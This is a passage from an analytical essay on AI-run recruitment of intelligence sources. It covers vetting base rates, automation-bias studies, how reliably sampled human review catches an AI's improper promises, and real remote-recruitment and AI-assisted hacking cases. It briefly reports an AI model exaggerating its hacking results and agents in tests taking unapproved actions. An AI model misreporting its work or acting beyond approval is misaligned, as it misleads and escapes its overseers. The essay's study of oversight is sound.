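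Even a perfect lie detector could only show whether a particular statement is a lie, and an intelligence service also needs to know whom the source is working for. A source controlled by an adversary can send true reports, as the doctor at Khost did, and an honest source may look shifty because he is terrified.

### Twenty bad sources among a thousand

Suppose a test could identify controlled sources directly and was right 98 per cent of the time about both genuine and controlled ones. Suppose also that a service runs 1,000 sources and an adversary controls 20 of them. These source numbers are invented, since no service publishes the real ones.

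The test catches 98 per cent of the 20, which is about 20. It also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 980 genuine sources, which is about 20 as well. So a source who fails this excellent test is as likely to be loyal as not. In general, if *a* is the test's accuracy and *p* is the share of sources who are controlled, the chance that a flagged source is controlled is

*ap* / (*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)).

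With a less accurate test, the genuine sources among those flagged soon far outnumber the others. The table also includes the accuracy of the contest's winner and of an ordinary person, generously assuming that each would be equally accurate with both groups.

| Accuracy | Controlled sources flagged | Genuine sources flagged | Chance that a flagged source is controlled | Controlled sources cleared |
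|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | about 20 | about 20 | 50% | fewer than 1 |
| 80% | 16 | 196 | 7.5% | 4 |
| 71% | 14 | 284 | 5% | 6 |
| 54% | 11 | 451 | 2% | 9 |

At 80 per cent accuracy, a service that dropped everyone who failed would lose 196 genuine sources to get rid of 16 bad ones. Some of the 196 would be people it had promised to protect. If Osman failed, he would still very probably be genuine.

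The result is still useful, because it raises the chance that he is controlled from 2 per cent to 7.5 per cent. That is far too low to justify dropping him, but high enough to justify searching him before he enters a base or waiting a month before showing him new equipment. How strong the evidence must be depends on what the service plans to do with it and who would suffer if it is wrong.

The service could also test him again, if the second test uses different evidence. If he failed because he is nervous, he will probably fail the same test next week. Checking whether he really works in the procurement office is more informative. Suppose this check is also 80 per cent accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's. Of the 212 sources already flagged, it would flag 13 controlled and 39 genuine ones again. One in four would now be controlled, and a counterintelligence team could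 investigate all 52 properly.

A pass is easier to misuse than an alarm. At 80 per cent accuracy, 788 sources pass and only four of them are controlled, so a pass offers modest reassurance. But an agency may be tempted to treat a source who has passed as safe and stop checking him, and an adversary would know this. If a hostile security service obtained the software, rehearsed its people against it and sent only 20 who could beat it, all 20 would pass and every alarm would be false. The experiments on courtroom clips and game shows do not measure accuracy against liars who have practised on the detector.

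The same test would do better at screening walk-ins at an embassy, because most of them are no use. Suppose 100 of 1,000 walk-ins are genuine and the test is 80 per cent accurate. It would flag 720 of the 900 bad ones and 20 of the good ones, so 97 per cent of its rejections would be right. This would spare the station many dangerous meetings, but it would also turn away a fifth of the people worth meeting. If Mulligan is right that many of history's best assets walked in, one of those 20 might have been worth more than avoiding all those meetings. An officer who read the transcripts of the 740 rejections would have a chance of finding that person.

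### Whether to ask at all

Participants in these experiments did not risk prison or execution. At most, they stood to change an opinion, lose less than a pound or give up a little space on a phone. People may resist persuasion far more strongly when their lives are at stake, or fear may make them rely more on a warm voice. Ethics boards would rightly reject an experiment that put people in such danger to find out.

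Researchers could close another gap more easily. The AI in the charity experiment was instructed to get a donation, and its score rose with the amount given. It never had to consider whether the person could afford to give or ought to be left alone. Its success therefore doesn't show whether it could judge that Osman should not be asked in the week of his wife's funeral.

In the week-long experiment, people made that sort of judgement themselves. Gressel and colleagues took several precautions, even though the request was only to install a harmless app. They screened volunteers for severe distress before enrolling them. Staff reviewed the conversations twice a day, and an alarm system flagged worrying words. The team also had rules for stopping a conversation and referring someone for help.

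A fairer test of judgement would include people whom a decent recruiter would leave alone. In a repeat of the charity experiment, some participants could mention, if they got the chance, that they were behind with the rent. The researchers would then count how often the AI and the canvassers stopped asking them for money. A persuader who took a pound from every one of these participants would get the lowest score on this test, although the existing measure would rank that persuader highest.

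## Experiments on people who approve AI recommendations

If a service doubts that its software can identify when Osman should be left alone, it can require an officer to approve the pitch, but this protects him only if she rejects bad recommendations. Researchers have tested doctors, military cadets and thousands of ordinary people in roughly her position by giving them advice that was sometimes wrong and counting how often they followed it.

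### Following bad advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An officer makes an error of commission if she approves Osman because the software scored him 91, although his file suggests that he is bait. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks the same signs because the software raised no alarm. Errors of commission are easier to measure. Researchers give people wrong advice in some cases and compare their mistakes with those of people who decide the same cases alone. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell whether people erred because they deferred to the advice or because the task was hard.

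*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites an experiment on how AI advice affected the decisions of 223 health professionals. Correct advice made them far more likely to reach the right decision, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without any.

Experience helps people resist wrong AI advice, though perhaps not enough. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 and 46 per cent correctly. Because these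 figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, part of each gap may come from losing the help of a right suggestion rather than from being misled. Even so, the very experienced radiologists, who read mammograms for a living, got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong.

The damage was smaller in an experiment on tissue samples, in which medical experts made an estimate, saw an AI's estimate, and could then revise their own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that in 67 of 560 assessments the expert crossed an important threshold to agree with the AI, rightly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. The wrong changes give an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent. The 560 assessments include cases in which the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher.

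### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a national security decision. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, that was attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In about a tenth of the rounds, they received no recommendation.

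Participants switched answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those who knew somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. If so, giving approving officers a one-day course on AI might make them slightly worse at the job. But switching wasn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. Participants also got only about half of the practice rounds right, no better than guessing, so they may have had good reason to listen to advice.

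*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that future officers did better on the same test. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who took the test in May 2025, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which a careful look was enough to find the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those shares again include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, the estimated shares are 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

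The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. The description made little difference to the civilians. A service would want its approving officers to respond as the cadets did, provided the description is accurate.

Training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries. The study also reports that people in both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure may overstate their distrust of AI because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

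### Whether the pair beats either one alone

A reviewer who makes mistakes can still be useful if she fixes more errors than she introduces. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, and in nearly all of them the person made the final decision. The table gives the pooled results as Hedges' *g*, the difference in average performance divided by the spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium.

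| Human and AI together, compared with | Effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever of the two did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the pair did worse than the better partner would have done alone. In one of the experiments, people alone were 55 per cent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. At identifying birds, people were 81 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the results differed because people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

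On this evidence, an approving officer adds most where her judgment is better than the AI's. She may well be better at telling whether Osman understands that he could be hanged, but may be worse at noticing that his travel records don't match his story. Unlike the researchers, she can't check whether she or the AI is more accurate, because no intelligence service has published the accuracy of either.

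*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, and those without had 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors, so the doctors who had access to it seem to have made little use of it.

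Later trials had better results. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions, reports that doctors who used GPT-4 to plan patients' care scored higher than those who didn't, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the doctor. Neither trial showed that adding a doctor automatically improved on the AI alone. GPT-4 is now an old model, and human reviewers would probably find it harder to improve the accuracy of stronger software.

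### What makes a better reviewer

Having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation takes little effort and seems to help. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI that looks for flaws in software, this reduces over-reliance on AI. An approving officer could read Osman's original messages, write down whether she would recruit him and why, and only then open the software's assessment. This does not fully solve the problem, because the medical experts and the cadets also gave their own answers first, and some of them still switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

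Explanations, such as the rationales that SCSP wants with each message, can make people's decisions worse. In the *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) experiment, people labelled items with different kinds of AI help. When the model was wrong, showing its verdict with its evidence and reasoning roughly halved the odds of a correct label, compared with no help. Help that left out the verdict also lowered accuracy, but chance could explain that difference. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that analyses written by a language model did not significantly change people's accuracy or how much they relied on an AI's recommendation.

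*Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easy to check. If a system says a man works in procurement and shows his name on three invoices, an officer can verify that in a minute, but she can't so quickly verify a claim that his tone suggests growing trust. A cautious design would show her the invoices and the contradictions in his story, and withhold the recommendation until she had formed a view.

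The effort of disagreeing also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. If an officer can approve Osman with one click but must write two pages to refuse him, the service has biased the decision towards approval before she opens the file. Bode (2025) writes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that deference to automated systems increases under stress. In the tissue experiment, time pressure didn't make experts defer more often, but their errors were larger.

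An officer also needs evidence about the software from another source. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) reports an experiment in which people read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying. With a poor AI adviser, they did worse than they would have alone. Once they learned how poor it was, their performance recovered. If the service knows how many of the software's past recommendations turned out to be bait, it should therefore tell the approving officer.

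The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that being accountable for the result can also affect automation bias. Much depends on what the officer must answer for. If her superiors judge her only by how the operation ends, agreeing with the software may be the safest course, since she can then put some of the blame on it. If she must defend her decision to a colleague before anyone knows the outcome, she needs to have reasons for it. She also needs the time and power to act on those reasons. Otherwise she is only what Elish called a "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

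### Green's objection

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that improvements like these are enough. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight, and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges did overrule bail algorithms, but typically to detain people the algorithms recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

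Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes bad software acceptable. An agency that would never let an algorithm decide alone buys one because a person will check its decisions. If the person can't check them, the promised oversight only gives the agency an excuse for using the software. This criticism applies well to a digital case officer, because the assurance that a human approves every recruitment may persuade a minister to allow it.

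His evidence also weakens the case for counting refusals, since an officer who refuses a third of the proposals may be refusing the wrong ones. An inspector would have to reopen some refused cases as well as some approved ones.

The best reply is that much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with no expertise in the task and no stake in the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found the bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who were paid by the task and had nothing riding on their answers when, for instance, they guessed whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Where such experts did show the bias, it was much weaker. The West Point results also support this reply,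 and Green himself mentions that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

This reply narrows his conclusion but doesn't overturn it. The radiologists were experts doing familiar work and still followed bad advice, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant. A service still needs someone with the authority to promise Osman protection, but that authority won't help an officer notice that Osman is bait.

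Green doesn't want software to make the decisions. He would require an agency to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then win public approval before using it. A secret service can't publish such a document, but it could give one to the congressional intelligence committees or the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. If officers missed most of the errors planted in the service's own tests, the service should not cite their approval as a safeguard.

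### Five hundred messages a day

All these experiments gave people a manageable number of cases. Suppose instead that one officer oversees 50 AI-run conversations with ten messages a day in each. That makes 500 messages, and at two minutes apiece she would need almost 17 hours to read them. So she reads a random 10 per cent. That day the software makes an improper promise in three messages, telling Osman and two others that the service will certainly get their children out. The chance that she sees at least one of the three is

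1 − (450/500 × 449/499 × 448/498) ≈ 0.27.

The part in brackets is the chance that all three promises are among the 450 messages she doesn't read, which is nearly three in four. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, she would have to read 316 messages, which takes ten and a half hours. This assumes she recognises an improper promise when she reads one.

Sampling is better for learning about the software than for protecting a particular person. If the software made three such promises every day, she would have about a four in five chance of finding one within five days. The service could then correct the fault, but Osman would already have read the promise made to him.

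A mandatory stop holds a message back until she has decided. Suppose a filter halts any message that seems to make a promise. To use invented rates, it catches nine improper promises in ten and wrongly halts 5 per cent of the other messages. On an average day it would send her about 28 messages, including 2.7 of the three improper promises, compared with 0.3 in her random sample. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take a little over four and a half hours.

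But about 25 of those 28 messages would be harmless, and *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using a warning system. The filter's misses may also be similar to one another. If the software writes "we look after our friends", the filter may let that phrase through to all three men. So the officer should still read a random sample of the messages the filter passes, mainly to find out what it misses.

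For some decisions, the service can do without a filter by denying the software any means of sending money, arranging a meeting or opening a new channel, so that nothing happens until a person acts. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that drew on 49 specialists, recommends setting limits like these early in a system's development because they make later human choices more meaningful.

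### Decisions without feedback

There seems to be no published experiment in which case officers approved or refused recruitments that an AI proposed. The closest work is on intelligence analysis. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) randomly gave some of their 30 participants an AI tool and had the others work without it. That design can show whether a tool helps an analyst, but not whether a superior would catch the tool's mistakes.

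An approving officer has some advantages over the people in these experiments. She has days to decide instead of seconds or minutes, she can send someone to check a fact, and she knows that someone may die if she is careless.

But the officer will rarely find out whether she was right. People in the aircraft experiment learned how they had done after each practice round, and a radiologist can eventually compare a reading with a biopsy. If the officer refuses Osman, she may never learn whether he was genuine, and if she approves him and he is bait, she may learn it six years later, when she has moved to another job. This makes it hard for her to learn when to trust the software, which is the skill that seems to separate good reviewers from bad ones.

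Recruitment recommendations are also harder to check. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in rounds where participants could verify the answer themselves, and most recruitments are more like the rounds where participants could not. They also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. The planted errors in the mammogram experiment were frequent, at 12 in 40. If a digital case officer were wrong about one source in fifty, its supervisors might see so few mistakes that they stopped looking for them.

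The participants also had nothing to gain from agreeing with the AI. The experiment therefore can't measure how much people are swayed by a personal stake in approving, such as the one held by the CIA managers who approved sources in Guatemala.

A service could test its own officers by slipping invented files with known flaws among the real ones. Recruitments are rare, so the test could use only a few files and would give a rough estimate. If officers approved eight of 20 flawed files, their true approval rate for such files could plausibly be between 19 and 64 per cent. Officers who knew that some files were fake might also read every file more carefully, which would improve their reviews but make the test a poor measure of how they normally work.

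## What remote and AI-run operations have shown

Invented files can test an officer's judgement, but real operations are better evidence of how intelligence services behave when nobody meets the people they recruit. As of autumn 2026, no public record shows an AI system deciding on its own to recruit someone and then running that person as a spy. In the known cases of remote recruitment, people seem to have made the important decisions, while AI produced some of the photographs, letters and forged documents. AI has had a larger role in breaking into computers and, reportedly, in selecting people to bomb.

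The closest reported example of AI choosing recruits comes from Europe. According to Intelligence Online's *Comment l'IA peut aider le renseignement européen à recruter des taupes* (2026), several European services are testing a tool that analyses data from Bauman university in Moscow, which the outlet calls the school of Russian military intelligence. The tool can help them identify potential recruits inside Russia's services. This is spotting, the first step of the recruitment cycle, which comes before the approach and the recruitment itself.

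### From a chat group to prison

Russian services have hired strangers through the messaging app Telegram to burn, film and vandalise things in Europe. In *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025), Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb of the Central Criminal Court traced one case from first contact to sentence. Dylan Earl, a drug dealer who lived with his parents in Leicester, joined a Telegram channel in June 2023 that promoted the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. He was soon in touch with someone using the names "Privet Bot" and "Lucky Strike". A CNN report carried by KRDO says he had his first target within days of contacting the account. He seems to have had little training. The Independent reports that Privet Bot told him to watch *The Americans*, a television drama about Soviet spies, and use it as a "manual".

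On 20 March 2024 Earl, then aged 20, offered the job to Jake Reeves, an online contact in south London. Reeves passed it to a friend from college, Nii Mensah, who brought in two more men, one of them effectively homeless. Before midnight they had set fire to a warehouse in Leyton that sent aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine. Mensah streamed the fire live to Earl. Flats stood five metres from the warehouse wall. Nobody was hurt, but the damage came to about £1.3 million. The CPS, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, says the three men at the scene did not know they were working for Wagner.

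The people paying Earl thought the job was clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Earl told a psychiatrist that he had received 5,000 euros. Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000, but the judge found no evidence that Mensah ever got it. Earl's handler, Privet Bot, then targeted a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair owned by a Russian dissident, whom Earl and Reeves also planned to kidnap. This time Privet Bot said that he must approve the fire himself and know the place and time in advance.

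After a disappointing result, a recruiter with no evident interest in the law imposed this checkpoint before a high-risk act. Nothing in the judge's account suggests that the recruiter meant to protect anyone, although the two buildings had 34 flats above them.

Police arrested Earl three weeks after the Leyton fire. Detectives found his exchanges with Privet Bot on his phone, according to Counter Terrorism Policing. He pleaded guilty to the arson and to preparing the Mayfair attacks, and claimed that his handlers had groomed him. The judge attributed his crimes mainly to "simple and ugly greed" and in October 2025 gave him 17 years in custody, including two for dealing cocaine. The three men who went to the warehouse got between seven and nine years each. The judge increased their sentences because the arson was connected to terrorism, but by less than she would have if they had known its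 purpose.

Privet Bot, the recruiting account on Telegram, seems to have been only partly automated. On Telegram, "bot" means only that an account has some automated features. OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024) describes what happened when reporters wrote to the account as an invented Estonian land surveyor. Menus asked for his language and country, and a prepared welcome followed. After that, a real person seemed to be typing. He asked about grenade launchers, offered $10,000 for burning military equipment or killing someone, and told the surveyor to practise with a petrol bomb. When the surveyor asked for an address, the recruiter told him to suggest his own targets. OCCRP knew of no sabotage linked to the account at the time, but the Earl case has since provided a link.

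Meduza's *We need eyes and ears* (2025) describes a journalist who tested another recruitment bot and got a reply within 30 minutes, apparently also from a human operator. RFE/RL's *The Russian Neo-Nazi Behind A Shadowy GRU Recruitment Campaign* traces a similar bot to a unit affiliated with Russian military intelligence. These look like ordinary human-staffed operations, in which a person chooses what to ask of each respondent, and none of this is evidence of AI.

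### The recruit who forged his secrets

Iranian handlers have used Telegram in much the same way in Israel. IBTimes UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran*, relaying a CNN investigation of May 2026, says handlers send thousands of messages offering money for small jobs, such as photographing a product in a supermarket. The jobs then become more serious. One army reservist filmed military bases, according to prosecutors, and his handler then asked him to kill his commander for about $33,000, which he did not do. Crissy (2026), in *Iran’s Israeli spy network*, counts dozens of arrests since September 2024 for tasks ranging from photographing officials to planning attacks.

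i24NEWS's *اتهام شابين إسرائيليين بالتجسس لصالح إيران* (2026) cites a report by Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, that some Israelis contact Iranians themselves and offer to work for money. A rule that a person must choose whom to recruit would do little in these cases, because the decision that matters is what to ask the volunteers to do.

The clearest alleged use of AI in the Iranian cases was by the recruits. Prosecutors say that Sagi Haik, 19, answered a question in a Telegram group about doing illegal things for money, then falsely told his handler that he had served in military intelligence. He allegedly got an acquaintance, Asaf Shitrit, to use AI to make two documents that bore the Israeli flag and purported to show secret plans to attack Iran. El Balad's *التجسس لصالح إيران.. اعتقال إسرائيليين زورا وثائق استخباراتية عن تل أبيب وطهران* reports that Haik received more than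 60,000 shekels through a digital wallet, and more through his bank.

Mulligan only suspected that assets were using AI to invent intelligence. Haik's indictment specifically alleges it, though an indictment isn't a conviction. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli man used ChatGPT in alleged Iran espionage case, prosecutor reveals* reports another case in which the alleged recruit used AI tools. Neither case shows AI on the handler's side. Spammers automated mass messaging long before language models existed, so a high volume of messages doesn't show that a language model wrote them.

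### Job adverts and invented faces

Chinese recruiters, by contrast, want people to supply reports rather than set fires. In June 2026 the security services of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, known as the Five Eyes, issued a joint bulletin warning of thousands of adverts. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* calls it their first of this kind.

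The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* describes how Chinese military intelligence officers or their associates recruit online. They pose as consultants, advertise for analysts on sites such as LinkedIn and Upwork, and rank the résumés by likely access to sensitive information. They interview by video if they have to. After a successful applicant writes a trial report on something like trade policy, the recruiters say the client wants more privileged material. The conversation moves to an encrypted app, and each report earns the applicant from a few hundred to several thousand dollars. Some recruiters never reveal whom they work for.

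Recruitment here has no obvious moment when an officer asks someone to spy. The applicant is drawn in gradually, through one paid task after another, so a checkpoint tied to a formal pitch might never be triggered.

Semafor's *Intelligence alliance warns of China’s spy recruiting efforts* says the bulletin reflected concern that Beijing was using AI to flood recruitment sites with deceptive offers. That may be true, but the bulletin does not mention AI. Beijing called the accusations fabricated.

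The evidence for smaller uses is firmer. In the same month, the Justice Department seized 13 websites of supposed consulting firms. A supporting affidavit alleges that the operators used AI-generated photographs and stolen identities. An FBI official said China's intelligence services were using AI to target Americans. The operators denied working for any government, and the press release mentions no trial.

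OpenAI had better evidence of AI use, because the requests went through its own system. Claims Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) summarises OpenAI's finding that a few accounts, probably from China, used its models to write to state-level American officials and policy analysts, inviting them to paid consultations. CyberScoop reports that the supposed sender was a Hong Kong firm called Nimbus Hub Consulting, and that the users hid their location but wrote their prompts in the simplified characters common in mainland China. OpenAI could see what its models wrote but had to infer who the users were, and its finding that they were probably from China does not identify an intelligence service.

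A Ukrainian case comes closest to the feigned love that SCSP's personas could offer. In UA.News' *The SBU exposed a soldier in Donetsk Oblast who had been recruited*, Ukraine's security service says Russian officers used AI to create pictures of nonexistent women and put them on dating sites. A lonely conscript allegedly gave one of these fake women his brigade's positions in return for the promise of a date. He faces up to eight years in prison. The account does not specify whether a person or an AI wrote the messages.

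### When no officer meets the recruit

A handler who never meets a recruit needs another way to check the work, and Earl's handler wanted video. The Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026) describes the same demand from "EL", an anonymous taskmaster who offered money for arson attacks on a car that had belonged to the British prime minister and on two houses linked to him. Roman Lavrynovych had never met EL and did not ask why he wanted the fires. After the first fire, Lavrynovych had only two seconds of film. EL sent him back to the scene the next day for more, but the car had gone and he got nothing.

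The recording a handler demands may also help convict the recruit. Police found videos of the Leyton fire on Earl's phone. A case officer who debriefs a recruit in a safe house doesn't need him to carry such evidence.

Lavrynovych was 21, immature, of low intellectual functioning, and sometimes too poor to feed himself. He wanted money partly for his father's medical treatment. An officer who met him in person might have noticed some of this, though a ruthless one might have seen it as a reason to recruit him. The prime minister's relatives were asleep upstairs when he set fire to their front door. He was sentenced to seven years. The judge called him a pawn for an unknown cause and did not name Russia or Telegram in his remarks, so the case is evidence about anonymous tasking but not a proven Russian operation.

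Israeli prosecutors have also charged a 14-year-old boy with doing paid tasks for a Telegram handler he believed was linked to Iran. Meeting the boy in person would have shown the handler that he was a child. Relatives can suffer too. Investigators say Haik's family received threats directly from the man he was working for, according to i24NEWS's *Israel arrests two citizens over alleged Iran espionage recruitment plot*.

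An Estonian security expert told OCCRP that this kind of recruitment was "trash fishing", with a very low success rate and almost no cost. Moore, then head of MI6, said that Russia had turned to criminals because it could not use its own people, and that the police usually caught them. This record hardly matters to the recruiter. Gabrielius Landsbergis, a former Lithuanian foreign minister, told CNN that Russia easily replaces anyone who is caught. For a traditional service, the same record would be a disaster, since each arrest might expose an officer.

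These cases do not show that meeting recruits in person keeps them safe. The man the CIA met at the consulate in Istanbul went to prison, and nobody publishes arrest rates for recruits who met an officer or for those who did not. Most of the people in these cases were also hired for a few crude jobs, whereas a service that wanted ten years of reports from Osman would have its own reasons to keep him out of prison. Remote recruitment does remove the danger to the officer, as using an AI persona would.

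### Software that did most of the hacking

AI has taken over more of the work in computer intrusion. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model, Claude, against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. It calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic attributes 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to the AI. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, for instance to approve the move from scouting a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to get further in, and the final choice of data to take.

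Some security researchers doubted that the AI had acted so independently. They complained that Anthropic had released too few technical traces for anyone else to check its account. As Claude's developer, Anthropic also has an interest in making it seem powerful. Anthropic said that Claude had exaggerated its findings and claimed to have passwords that did not work, so people still had to check the results. The percentages are best read as one company's estimate, based on records that outsiders haven't seen.

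Even if the estimate is right, the share of the work people did doesn't show how much control they had. An officer who approved Osman's recruitment and the photographing of the ledger, and left everything else to software, would also have done a small fraction of the work. Her control would depend on whether she understood the case and could have stopped it.

The hackers' approval points look much like SCSP's checkpoints and Privet Bot's demand to approve the second fire. In the few cases where outsiders can see how decisions were divided, America's rivals kept a person at the steps where a mistake would harm their own interests. That weakens the factual basis for arguing that others must drop human approval because rivals will. The sample is tiny, though, and none of these approvals was meant to protect recruits.

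An intelligence service also cannot assume that AI agents will act only when told to, because agents in tests during 2026 took unapproved actions that affected real people.

### Twenty seconds for a name

A troubling account of people approving names from a machine comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. They said it scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 people. The army approved wide use of its lists after officers checked a sample by hand and found the system about 90 per cent accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man.

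The army denied this. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently under international law. The two accounts may differ partly over what to call the software, but they directly conflict over what the analysts did. Outsiders don't have the review records that would settle it.

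If the officers are right, one person spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks, and a 10 per cent error rate would mean that 3,700 people were listed wrongly. Checking each person's sex would catch few of these errors, since most of the 3,700 were presumably men.

A digital case officer would put an approving officer in a similar position. Software would rank a large population from traces in data, and she would see each name together with its score, with more names waiting. She would also be tempted to check whatever is quickest. For Osman, that might be whether he really works in the procurement office, when she most needs to know whether he is bait. The experiments on automation bias suggest that she would be inclined to trust the score even if she had more time.

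But recruiting someone is very different from bombing them. A bombing kills the person and often others nearby, whereas Osman can ignore a first message or refuse the pitch. An officer recruiting him also has weeks to send someone to look, ask another source, or wait. She does not need thousands of recruits, so she has less excuse to hurry. These advantages disappear if the service uses her time to approve more people instead of examining each one, and they are weaker than they seem if the first message alone could send Osman to prison.

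Lavender is therefore poor evidence of what would happen to a small, careful programme, but it is a better warning about one where success is measured by the number of names approved.

### The far end of the conversation

Nearly everything known about remote recruitment comes from people who were caught. They may be more careless than the rest, and jobs that went smoothly did not lead to trials. Shin Bet reported that attempts to recruit Israelis rose by 400 per cent in 2025, a year in which prosecutors charged 25 people with spying for Iran. Better detection could account for some of that rise, and the number of undetected recruits is unknown. Records can also be lost. A message deleted by one side in a Telegram secret chat disappears for both, and police never recovered much of what Earl wrote to another contact.

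Security services also choose which cases to publicise. In July 2026, Russia's FSB said that it had detained 46 users of a Telegram dating bot, aged 12 to 22, and that Ukrainian intelligence had pushed them into sabotage. Meduza's *Russia’s FSB says it detained 46 users of a Telegram dating bot* (2026) points out that the chats in the FSB's video evidence were on a different, Russian app. This discrepancy is a good reason to treat both the FSB's story and the Ukrainian service's account of the invented women with some care, though it doesn't show that the FSB's whole story is false.

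AI companies see only what passes through their own products, so an intelligence service that ran an open model on its own machines would not appear in a report by OpenAI or Anthropic. Leaks depend on who decides to talk, and the officers who spoke about Lavender may have been those most troubled by it. Western services hardly feature in this evidence, apart from the report about the Bauman data, because Western prosecutors have no reason to charge people their own services recruited.

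The absence of a known AI case officer is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Police who seize a recruit's phone can read the messages, but they usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote them, and the recruit may not know either. The proof would be on the recruiter's servers, which the arresting police can't reach.
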